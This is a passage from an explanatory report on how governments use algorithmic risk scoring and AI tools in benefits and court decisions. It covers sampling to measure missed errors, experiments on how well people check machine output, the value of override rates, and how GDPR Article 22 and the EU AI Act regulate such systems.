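Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which staff had labelled worth investigating. In ordinary work, caseworkers picked out only about 7% of people. Because of this difference, a threshold of 0.56 selected too many applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the number. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

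Any model that learns only from investigated cases has a similar weakness. For example, two districts might each have 10,000 claimants and errors in 5% of claims. Staff might check 1,000 claims in the first district and find 50 errors, but check only 100 in the second and find 5. If the agency treats unchecked claims as correct, the first district appears to have ten times as many errors. The agency then uses the model to send more officials there, and they find more errors, which appear to confirm the model.

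Leaving the unchecked claims out of the data avoids this mistake but creates another. If staff have never checked claims from self-employed cleaners, for example, the model estimates their risk from other people's cases. If that estimate is too low, officials don't check the cleaners' claims, so they never get the results that would correct it.

Checking a random sample of the cases the model did not select can show roughly how many errors it missed. In the earlier example, staff checked the top 2,000 of 100,000 applications and corrected 800 errors. If they also check 1,000 of the other 98,000 at random, they will find about 43 errors. This suggests that about 4,200 errors were missed, give or take 1,200, and that the scores helped officials catch only about one error in six. HMRC's travel checks did not include such a sample.

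The sample also provides better examples for the next version of the model. Each randomly chosen case should count 98 times in training, because it stands for 98 unselected ones, while each case from the top 2,000 counts once. Without this weighting, the high-risk cases would still dominate the training data.

The SNAP risk model has this advantage because it was trained on randomly chosen cases. The Dutch benefits model also learned from some random cases, but at first mainly from cases officials had already handled. Random selection also can't correct an unfair definition of error. For example, officials who treat a missing signature as grounds for reclaiming a benefit will do so however the file was selected.

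The Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism would go much further. Its *Principes voor profilering* (2026) recommends that government stop selecting people with data-driven profiles and check either a random selection or everyone. On the example's figures, the scores are clearly better than random selection. With the scores, 2,000 checks would find 800 errors and burden 1,200 people who had done nothing wrong, whereas 2,000 random checks would find about 100 errors and burden 1,900 such people.

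The commission would reply that agencies often lack evidence that their profiles work this well, and that several agencies may repeatedly select the same people, which does not show up in any one agency's figures. Amsterdam's pilot shows that the lack of evidence is a serious concern. With a regular random sample, which German tax law requires alongside risk-based selection, agencies could at least check whether a profile finds enough extra errors to justify its use.

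### The burden of being selected

Dutch ministers stressed that the risk model never decided anything, because an official always assessed the application. That assessment guards against some errors, because the official can clear someone whom the model wrongly selected. An agency that can't check everyone also needs some way to choose whom to check.

Suppose two parents both forgot to sign their childcare contracts, and the model selects only one of them for review. An official correctly applies a harsh rule and reclaims that parent's money, while the other parent keeps theirs. However careful the official is, they never see the second file, so the model's selection has in effect determined which parent the rule applies to. The EU Court of Justice recognised a related problem in its SCHUFA judgment, which held that a score can itself count as a decision if others rely on it heavily.

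People whose applications are correct also face delayed payments or a visit from an investigator. How much this harms them depends largely on what the agency does between selecting a case and deciding it. A SNAP reviewer who compares a payslip with a form may need only a few minutes and no contact with the household, and may find that the household should receive more, while an investigation can hold up a household's rent money for months.

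Besides keeping payments going during a check, agencies can tell people which fact is in doubt, which is much easier with a flag than with a score. They can also make sure a selection doesn't affect someone for years. The Dutch Benefits Agency has since deleted all "treat differently" marks more than a year old and tightened the rules for adding new ones.

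## How well officials check machine output, and what makes a check work

An official who reviews a machine's output can improve it by catching errors, but can also make it worse by changing something that was right. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *h* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Then:

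error rate after review = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *h*

Suppose a program gets 5% of decisions wrong, and reviewers fix half of the errors but wrongly change 2% of the correct decisions. Out of 10,000 decisions, 500 start out wrong, and the reviewers fix 250 of them. They also wrongly change 190 of the 9,500 correct ones. That leaves 440 wrong decisions, or 4.4%, so 10,000 reviews reduce the number of errors by only 60.

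The same reviewers would do more for a worse program and would harm a better one:

| Program's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11.6% |
| 10% | 6.8% |
| 5% | 4.4% |
| 2% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 2.5% |

With these reviewers, the break-even point is an error rate of about 4%. As programs improve, a check that used to help can therefore start to make the output worse, unless reviewers also become less likely to change correct results. Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors, because rare errors are easy to miss.

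The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they seldom are. If an official wrongly lifts a suspension of Child Benefit, the agency pays an ineligible person for longer, but if the official wrongly leaves it in place, a family goes without money. A review that hardly changes the number of errors can still be worthwhile if it replaces serious errors with minor ones.

### Wrong advice followed and good advice ignored

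*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake in the same people. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for food assistance but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The questions were hard because the researchers modelled them on errors that quality-control auditors often find in agencies' work.

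A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers prepared right and wrong suggestions in advance, so they could set how often the chatbot was wrong, from never to 21 times in 45.

| Accuracy of the chatbot | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

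Good advice helped a great deal, but caseworkers with the best chatbots scored lower than if they had copied every suggestion, which would have given them at least 96%. On the hardest questions, they scored only 65% even when the chatbot was always right.

Wrong suggestions from the chatbot roughly halved caseworkers' accuracy. On 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, the control group got 38% right, compared with just under 20% for caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion and 73% for those who saw a correct one. On the four easiest of these questions, which most caseworkers could answer without the chatbot, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy from 75% to 30%.

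Automation bias and underuse of good advice can both occur because people cannot tell good advice from bad. The caseworkers said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and they followed a poor chatbot about as often as a good one. Their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). People who follow most advice without being able to judge it will accept many wrong suggestions and reject many right ones. Telling them to trust the machine less would lead them to accept fewer wrong suggestions but also to reject more right ones.

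On the 35 questions, caseworkers answered correctly after 18.5% of wrong suggestions and incorrectly after 27% of correct ones. A real chatbot built for caseworkers was 85% accurate on the study's questions. Using these rates in the formula, caseworkers' final answers with such a chatbot would be about 65% accurate, much better than the 38% they achieved without help but much worse than the chatbot alone. Whether a person with AI is an improvement therefore depends on whether the alternative is the person alone or the machine alone.

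Government officials would probably do better than these caseworkers. They usually specialise in fewer programmes and can look up a rule, whereas the researchers asked the caseworkers not to use other tools. Only 4% of the caseworkers said they were very familiar with the material. But officials do make the errors these questions are based on. The effects may differ in size for officials, but an official facing an unfamiliar rule is in much the same position as the caseworkers.

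### Advice that a reviewer can check

Reviewers did better in an experiment on court papers, where they could compare each suggestion with its source. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, a US court can grant a default judgment, which may allow the creditor to take part of the person's wages. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County reviews up to 30,000 requests for these judgments a year. Its staff have an average of four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements.

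Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with the court's judges and lawyers to build a tool for this work. It reads the file, which averages 55 pages, and recommends whether the case meets each of seven requirements. It quotes the relevant passages and highlights them in the original documents.

The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them access to the tool. Each student then reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Averaged over the seven requirements, students without the tool were right about 88% of the time. Students with it were right about 94% of the time and took 26% less time per requirement. The tool alone was right about 93% of the time, so the students using it added little to its accuracy, but unlike the caseworkers, they did not reduce it. They caught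 most of its mistakes, though they accepted a few that students without the tool would have avoided.

The largest gains came on requirements that involved searching many pages for one fact, such as the balance when the original lender wrote off the debt. Students with the tool made 62% fewer errors on that requirement. Checking a quoted figure takes much less time than finding it. This advantage is smaller in a disability claim, where the danger is that the summary leaves out a page. In the debt cases, the law mostly required particular pieces of evidence to be in the file, which a quotation can confirm.

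The court's record suggests that working conditions matter too. The court had granted all 92 requests in a sample, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Students without the tool rejected 8 of the 11 cases they saw with such defects, and students with it rejected 9. As in the Colorado trial, people without AI did much better than the routine process once they had more time and knew that someone would assess their work. The students also had a checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacked. The numbers are small, and nobody tested time, training and the checklist separately.

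The students' thoroughness also led them to wrongly reject cases that had no such defect, about 35 of 193 without the tool and about 18 with it. By a simple count of errors, granting every request would have been the most accurate policy, with 11 wrong outcomes in 204, compared with about 38 for students without the tool and 20 with it. This illustrates the formula's point about rare errors. But the two kinds of error differ in harm. After a wrong rejection, a debt-buying company loses time and perhaps a valid claim, while a wrong judgment can take wages from someone who never spoke in court. With the tool, students stopped 9 bad judgments and made about 18 wrong rejections, so their review was worthwhile if a bad judgment is more than twice as harmful as a wrong rejection.

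### Contrary evidence in plain view

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three Dutch experiments that found no automation bias. Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. A table showed a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe. Half of them read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

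| Participants | Followed the score when it came from an algorithm | Followed it when it came from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences among members of the public were small enough to be due to chance. Civil servants trusted the algorithm less than the experts. However, they answered only weeks after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government, and about a third of them named the scandal as an example of how government uses algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller and could be due to chance.

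The second experiment found some evidence that people follow advice selectively. When the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname, 12.3% of participants of Dutch descent followed the score, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. This result is borderline, significant only in the one-sided test that the researchers had planned. Among the civil servants the pattern was reversed, with 5.0% following the score for the Moroccan surname and 8.3% for the Dutch one, which may also be an effect of the scandal.

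These experiments are reassuring about what people do when they can see evidence against a machine's output. We learn little from them about whether people stop looking for such evidence, because the personnel officer's evaluation was in the next column. An official who sees only a risk score, or a summary without the physiotherapist's note, has to find the evidence. The experiments also had no right answer, so we can't tell whether people who reject a 95% accurate score about nine times out of ten are using good judgement or neglecting good advice.

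### A biased program that people mostly ignored

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train two kinds of program to recommend job and loan applicants: a "generic" one that took gender and nationality into account, and a "fair" one that did not.

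Then 1,411 personnel and banking staff chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some had no program, some had the fair one and some had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed. The researchers told those with the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The staff did not follow the fair program any more often than the generic one. Even when a program's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendation. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the advice.

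But the advice still changed the pattern of their choices. Without a program, the staff tended to favour women. With the fair program this preference disappeared, and with the generic program, which strongly favoured men, the staff favoured men too. A small influence on each decision is hard to notice, but it adds up over hundreds of decisions if it is always in the same direction. An agency's officials could therefore disagree with a program often and still end up with its bias.

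The staff's own preferences for certain types of applicant affected decisions about as much with a program as without one. In later interviews, 13 participants said they saw their role as representing their employer's view and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, a sensible step that the experiment did not test.

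The 55% figure is a poor guide to how often officials would follow a machine, because choosing the better of two applicants is unlike applying the legal conditions for a benefit. The result is more relevant where officials can choose freely between people, such as when deciding whom to investigate or who gets a training place.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What participants could check the advice against | Result | Main difference from an official's work |
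|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers and a chatbot | Their own knowledge | Followed much wrong advice and neglected much good advice | Officials know fewer programmes better and can look up the rules |
| Law students and debt cases | Highlighted passages in the file | Caught most mistakes and worked faster | Staff have less time and far more cases |
| School board | A conflicting evaluation on the same screen | No more trust in an algorithm than in an expert | Officials often have to search for conflicting evidence |
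| Personnel and banking staff | A few facts about each applicant | Mostly ignored advice but absorbed its bias | Officials usually apply legal criteria |

How well people checked the output probably depended more on what they could verify than on who they were. Experience alone does not seem to be enough. The EDPS cites a study of 27 radiologists whose accuracy fell significantly when an AI system gave wrong suggestions, whatever their level of experience. Explanations do not always help either. In another study the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and they chose worse when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation. A quotation from the file gives the reader something to verify, which such an explanation does not. However, the court experiment compared students who had the whole tool with students who had none of it, so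 it does not show how much the quotations contributed.

The studies also made different comparisons. The Dutch study compared trust in an algorithm with trust in a human expert, so it could find equal trust even if people trusted both too much. The others compared people who had advice with people who had none.

None of the experiments covered a long period in which the machine was nearly always right. The least accurate chatbot was wrong almost half the time, and the court study took four hours, including training. In practice, an official may approve correct results for weeks before a wrong one appears. According to the EDPS, people become less vigilant when errors are rare. The experiments may therefore overstate how many errors officials would catch in an established system.

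### Why an override rate proves little

Agencies often cite how frequently officials override a system. Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that someone will suffer further domestic violence, and an external audit found that police officers accepted its assessment in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this as a reason to ask whether the officers were exercising their own judgement. The question is fair, but the acceptance rate is not enough to answer it, because a perfect reviewer would also accept 95% of the assessments from a system that was right 95% of the time.

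The earlier example shows how little the rate reveals. Reviewers there overrode 440 of 10,000 decisions, of which 500 were wrong. The same number of overrides could have had very different results:

| Wrong decisions corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|
| 440 | 0 | 60 (0.6%) |
| 250 | 190 | 440 (4.4%) |
| 0 | 440 | 940 (9.4%) |

The override rate is more useful if the agency also knows how often the system is wrong. If the system is wrong in 20% of cases and officials override it in 5%, they catch at most a quarter of the errors. A sudden change in the rate, or a large difference between two offices with similar cases, is worth investigating. But a target for overrides would be a mistake, because officials could meet it by changing correct results.

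### Does a human check make bad systems acceptable?

Some critics think that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when officials follow them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, so the policies provide a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial system on the grounds that an official will catch its errors. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

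Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports any human check it plans. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

HMRC defended its Child Benefit suspensions by saying that staff had made each one themselves, which is an example of what Green describes. The EDPS takes a similar view of flawed systems, and says in its checklist for EU institutions that a system should not go into use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

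One objection to Green is that people sometimes catch errors. Green mentions the child welfare staff in Allegheny County, who overrode many of their model's mistaken scores, and the law students are a more recent example. These cases weaken the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but they barely affect his proposal, which would allow a human check if evidence supported it.

Human oversight can also be defended on the basis of values. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, argues that involving people in AI decisions is a normative and political choice, which societies may still want to make even if machines could do the overseeing. Many claimants would probably agree, but those who want a person to consider their case presumably want someone who can change the result, so this defence also needs evidence that the check works.

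Others accept that overseers are fallible and try to design institutions accordingly. The EDPS describes a proposal by Johann Laux called institutionalised distrust, which draws on how democracies limit officials' power. Agencies would have to justify each system, rotate the people who oversee it, involve several people in decisions and publish tests of how well the oversight works. People affected could go to court. The EDPS warns that this may fail if the organisation's norms are biased, as the interviews with the personnel and banking staff suggest they can be.

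Green's remedy has its own weakness, because the system an agency uses may differ from the one it presented for approval, as HMRC's rollout differed from its pilot. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes a proposal for American agencies that could help. An agency would have to go through a new procedure if an update to an AI system in effect changed the rule it applies. Courts would also defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

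Caputo's approach would also be easier to apply on a large scale. US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact, and holding a serious public debate about each would take a great deal of work. One audit can cover millions of decisions. But a system can pass an audit with 99% accuracy and still be wrong about a particular family, which then needs someone who can look at its case.

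Green is therefore right that an agency should not use the promise of a human check to justify a system that is not good enough. His argument is not a reason to remove checks that have been shown to work, or to leave people without a check while a better system is being built.

### Measures that could improve a check

The EDPS's 2025 report takes four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need the power to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to act on their judgement, and the intention to prevent harm. In May 2026 the EDPS turned its advice into a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The checklist does not test legal compliance, and most of its measures rest on less evidence than readers might expect of a checklist.

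| Measure | What the checklist asks for | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to override | The job description states it, and the control is easy to reach | Mostly from failures, such as Poland's jobseeker profiling, where some managers forbade overrides |
| Authority to halt the system | Staff can stop everything if they suspect a general fault, without reprisal | Also from failures; HMRC opened its largest weekly number of enquiries after managers knew something was wrong |
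| Time and workload limits | A maximum number of cases per shift, no other tasks at the same time, breaks after demanding decisions | Indirect; the law students outperformed court staff but had other advantages too |
| Independent second reviewers | Two people separately assess decisions with serious effects, and a set procedure resolves disagreements | None of the four experiments tested it; the arithmetic supports some versions |
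| Planted errors | Regular tests with artificial errors that harm nobody | Some, from training in other fields |
| Logged overrides | A record and analysis of every override | Needed for measurement, but no evidence that logging alone improves decisions |
| Sampling | Regular checks of a set share of decisions, with different outcomes represented | Sound statistics, if the sample is large enough and auditors recognise errors |

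Giving officials authority over machine output does little if their agency rewards them for not using it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for reviewing debt notices, but management set targets for the number of notices and many employees processed them without a proper review, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor. An agency that limits cases per shift therefore also has to set targets that officials can meet while reading the files.

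More time may not help if officials spend it badly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 test answers. The groups had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. The researchers recorded participants' experiences but did not measure how many errors they found. Concentrating on known weaknesses leaves unknown ones undiscovered, so an agency would still need to check some cases at random.

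A second reviewer can help or do harm, depending on how the agency combines the two opinions. Suppose again that the program is wrong in 5% of cases and each reviewer catches half of the errors and spoils 2% of the correct results. If the reviewers make their mistakes independently, the results are:

| Rule | Errors caught | Correct results spoiled | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 50% | 2% | 4.4% |
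| Two reviewers, and either can change the result | 75% | 4% | 5.0% |
| Two reviewers, and both must agree to change it | 25% | 0.04% | 3.8% |
| Two reviewers, and a third decides if they disagree | 50% | 0.1% | 2.6% |

If either reviewer can change the result, the second cancels out the benefit of the first. Sending disagreements to a third person works best here, and that person would see only about 6% of cases. These gains depend on the reviewers working separately. If the second can see the first's decision, or if both read the same incomplete summary, they will tend to make the same mistakes.

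Planted errors have been used longest outside government offices. At airports, software called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS also cites research on industrial control rooms in which people who had experienced failures during training showed less automation bias. An agency could do something similar by putting altered copies of old cases among the new ones, as long as it removes them before they lead to a letter or payment. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because officials who practise only on invented facts will not get better at noticing other problems, such as a missing page.

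Agencies can also use planted errors to measure how well officials check. If officials find 50 of 100 planted errors, the true share they catch is probably between 40% and 60%. To find out how many correct results officials wrongly change, an experienced colleague can re-examine a random sample of logged overrides without seeing whether the file's current outcome supports the official or the machine. Checking a random sample of the results officials left unchanged shows how many errors remain. With these figures, an agency can work out whether its reviews do more good than harm, which it can't do from the override rate alone.

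### How many cases to sample

The EDPS's checklist gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate, but the number of cases in the sample matters more than the percentage. The formula for finding a missing theme in a consultation works for errors too. If an error occurs in a small share *p* of cases, it gives a simple rule for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example:

cases to sample ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

| How often the error occurs | Cases to sample |
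|---|---|
| 5% | 60 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |

An office that makes 500 decisions a year and checks 10% of them would review 50, giving it only about a 40% chance of finding an error that affects 1% of its cases. At the same rate, an agency that makes 5 million decisions would have to review 500,000, far more than it needs for this purpose and probably more than its auditors could read carefully.

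If auditors check 300 random cases and find no errors, the agency can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. There may still be errors, and a rate just below 1% would mean almost 10,000 wrong decisions in a million.

All this assumes that the auditors recognise an error. If they notice only half of the errors, they need to check twice as many cases, or about 600 to find an error that occurs in 1% of them. They also need enough cases from each group that the system might treat differently. A national sample of 300 would include only about six from a region with 2% of the claims. Auditors would have to sample about 300 claims there as well to have a 95% chance of finding an error that affects 1% of them.

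## When the law requires a person in the decision

An audit sample can cover a system well without including a particular family's case. The law determines whether an official must consider that case before the agency decides it. In some laws the requirement depends on how the agency reaches the decision, and in others on what the software is for or how much harm a mistake could do.

### Article 22, element by element

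In the EU, the main rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, meaning those that no official takes or reviews before they apply. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, sets out three conditions for the rule to apply. There must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal effect or affect the person in a similarly significant way.

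"Decision" has a wide meaning and is not limited to formal rulings. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

"Solely" causes more trouble, because an agency could try to avoid the rule by having an employee click a button. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The court staff in Los Angeles who had four minutes for a 55-page file might have had the authority and competence, but they could hardly have considered all the relevant data.

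The same guidelines give entitlement to child or housing benefit as an example of a legal effect. An award counts as well as a refusal. The Dutch child benefit decisions that software makes without an official therefore fall under Article 22 even when the family gets what it asked for.

If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. The person does not have to object first, because the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

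There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. Agencies can seldom use the first two, because a benefit claim is not based on a contract and someone who needs the money is not really free to refuse. They therefore usually need a law that authorises the automation, and several countries have passed one.

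Such a law must also protect the people affected. Article 22 lists minimum safeguards for decisions based on contracts or consent but doesn't specify them for authorising laws. In 2023, the CJEU held that these laws, too, must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their views and contest the decision. A law can therefore delay an official's involvement until after the decision, but it can't remove it altogether. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records in disability benefit cases, also need either explicit consent or a legal basis in a substantial public interest.

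### The SCHUFA judgment

The 2023 case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. The company disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to order further disclosure, so the applicant sued the state in a Wiesbaden court, which referred the question to the CJEU.

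SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters.

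The court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew but would have had no duty to explain, as the law firm TLT points out. The CJEU did not decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. It sent the case back to Wiesbaden to consider whether a German law authorised the scoring, according to Michalsons, another law firm.

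The argument applies to government most easily when one body calculates a score and another acts on it, as when the Dutch Benefits Agency passed risk scores to its teams of fraud investigators or when a vendor scores claims for a city. It is less compelling when one office does both, because that office has to answer for the score anyway. But the court also reasoned that an organisation should not be able to avoid Article 22 by calling the step that settles the outcome mere preparation, and that reasoning still applies to a single office.

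### A transfer, a match, a score and a draft

A data transfer alone is not a decision about a person, so Article 22 does not apply when a population register sends someone's address to a benefits agency. Other rules do apply, including the duty to inform the people concerned, which the CJEU enforced in *Bara*. A transfer can still trigger a decision. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank reports a child benefit award and the Benefits Agency's software starts paying child budget, the award of child budget is a decision for which the Benefits Agency is responsible.

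Article 22 also does not restrict a data match until someone acts on it. In HMRC's 2025 Child Benefit checks, staff made each suspension, so the process was formally not solely automated. But every enquiry led to a suspension, so under the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment the match had probably become the decision, although the UK has left the EU and the judgment does not bind its courts. Under the 2026 process, a match leads first to a request for information, which has a much smaller effect than a lost payment.

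Officials at the Dutch Benefits Agency did not know an application's risk score, so they could not have relied on it when they cut a benefit. The agency used the score only to choose whom to check. Whether Article 22 covers that choice depends on what happens to the people selected. A quick check of documents would not be significant enough, but an unannounced home visit or a wait of several months for a first payment might be. The SCHUFA judgment does not settle this, because the loan applicant in that case was refused outright.

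A drafted refusal clearly has legal effect once the agency sends it, so whether a person made the decision depends on what the official did first. An official who reads the file, decides and then uses the draft has made the decision, while one who signs a stack of drafts without opening the files probably has not. An official who reads only a machine-written summary is somewhere in between, because they may have thought hard about the case but did not consider all the relevant data, and may not know that any was missing.

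Courts will need evidence of whether an official reviewed a draft decision or only signed it. The SCHUFA phrase "in almost all cases" is of limited help, because a high acceptance rate may only mean that the drafts are good. Courts could learn much more from records of which documents the official opened, how long the review took and how many deliberately planted errors the official caught. An agency without such records may find it hard to prove that its officials reviewed the drafts.

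### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the provision would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission's text would instead have allowed automated decisions under certain conditions. The change in wording could affect who has to prove what, and how narrowly courts read the exceptions.

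EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the member states' first compromise text had dropped the Commission's new structure. A later draft, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in May, still describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But it keeps another of the Commission's changes, which would let a company automate a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would help banks and insurers far more than benefits agencies, which rely on laws that authorise automated decisions.

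The proposal has not passed, so the existing Article 22 continues to apply. The Council announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October in its press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on a final text can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

### What the AI Act counts as high-risk

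The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their purpose. An annex lists high-risk uses, including AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

Adding an official can take a decision out of Article 22, but it does not stop the AI system from being high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain that human intervention does not by itself change the classification, because the Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system. The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 June (McCann FitzGerald, *Essential Services Spotlight*, 2026).

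The AI Act is narrower than Article 22 in other ways. It does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so the decision tree for Dutch child benefit is probably outside it. The annex also has no general entry for tax assessments, and the Act's preamble says that AI for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement. Although Article 22 applies to both tax and benefits agencies, a tax agency could therefore run a model with serious consequences for taxpayers without most of the duties a benefits agency would have under the Act.

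### The exemption for preparatory work

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must meet at least one of four conditions, which the Commission reproduces on its *Article 6* page. The examples below mostly follow the Act's preamble, and the last column applies the conditions to a benefits agency.

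| Exempt task | Example | Where the exemption probably ends |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents by type, finding duplicate applications | Ranking the applicants |
| Improving finished human work | Polishing a letter that an official has written | Supplying the reasons for a refusal |
| Detecting departures from past decisions | Pointing out an office that suddenly refuses far more claims | Changing those decisions without proper human review |
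| Preparatory task | Translating or indexing a file, linking it to other records | Judging what the file shows about the claimant |

None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or behaviour. A risk score for a benefit applicant is therefore profiling. The Dutch ministers' defence was that an official always assessed the application. That would not exempt a similar model from the high-risk category, because the model would still profile applicants for benefits.

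Summaries are harder to classify. A program that shortens a disability file looks like preparation, but what it leaves out could decide the claim. If the program also rates how severe the disability is, it evaluates the claimant's health and the exemption no longer applies. If it only selects passages, lawyers could argue for or against the exemption. The opening words about materially influencing the outcome favour strict treatment, but the Act then lists preparatory tasks among the exempt cases. A cautious agency would treat the program as high-risk if officials usually decide without reading the file.

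An agency also can't avoid the rules by dividing a process into small steps. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft guidelines extend high-risk status to AI agents that coordinate their actions and exclude only genuinely separable parts that do strictly procedural or preparatory work.

The provider, usually the company that developed the system, decides for itself whether an exemption applies. It must document its assessment beforehand and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* kept the duty to register but shortened the entry, which no longer has to include a summary of the grounds for the exemption. A claimants' group can therefore find out that a provider has declared a tool exempt and under which condition, but not why.

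### Duties in Articles 14, 26 and 27

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a limited safeguard, given that the Los Angeles caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one.

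Article 26 deals with the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer. A benefits agency must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them
- follow the provider's instructions, and ensure that the data it feeds in are relevant and representative
- monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents
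- keep the system's logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them
- register its use of the system, and tell people that it uses high-risk AI to make or assist decisions about them

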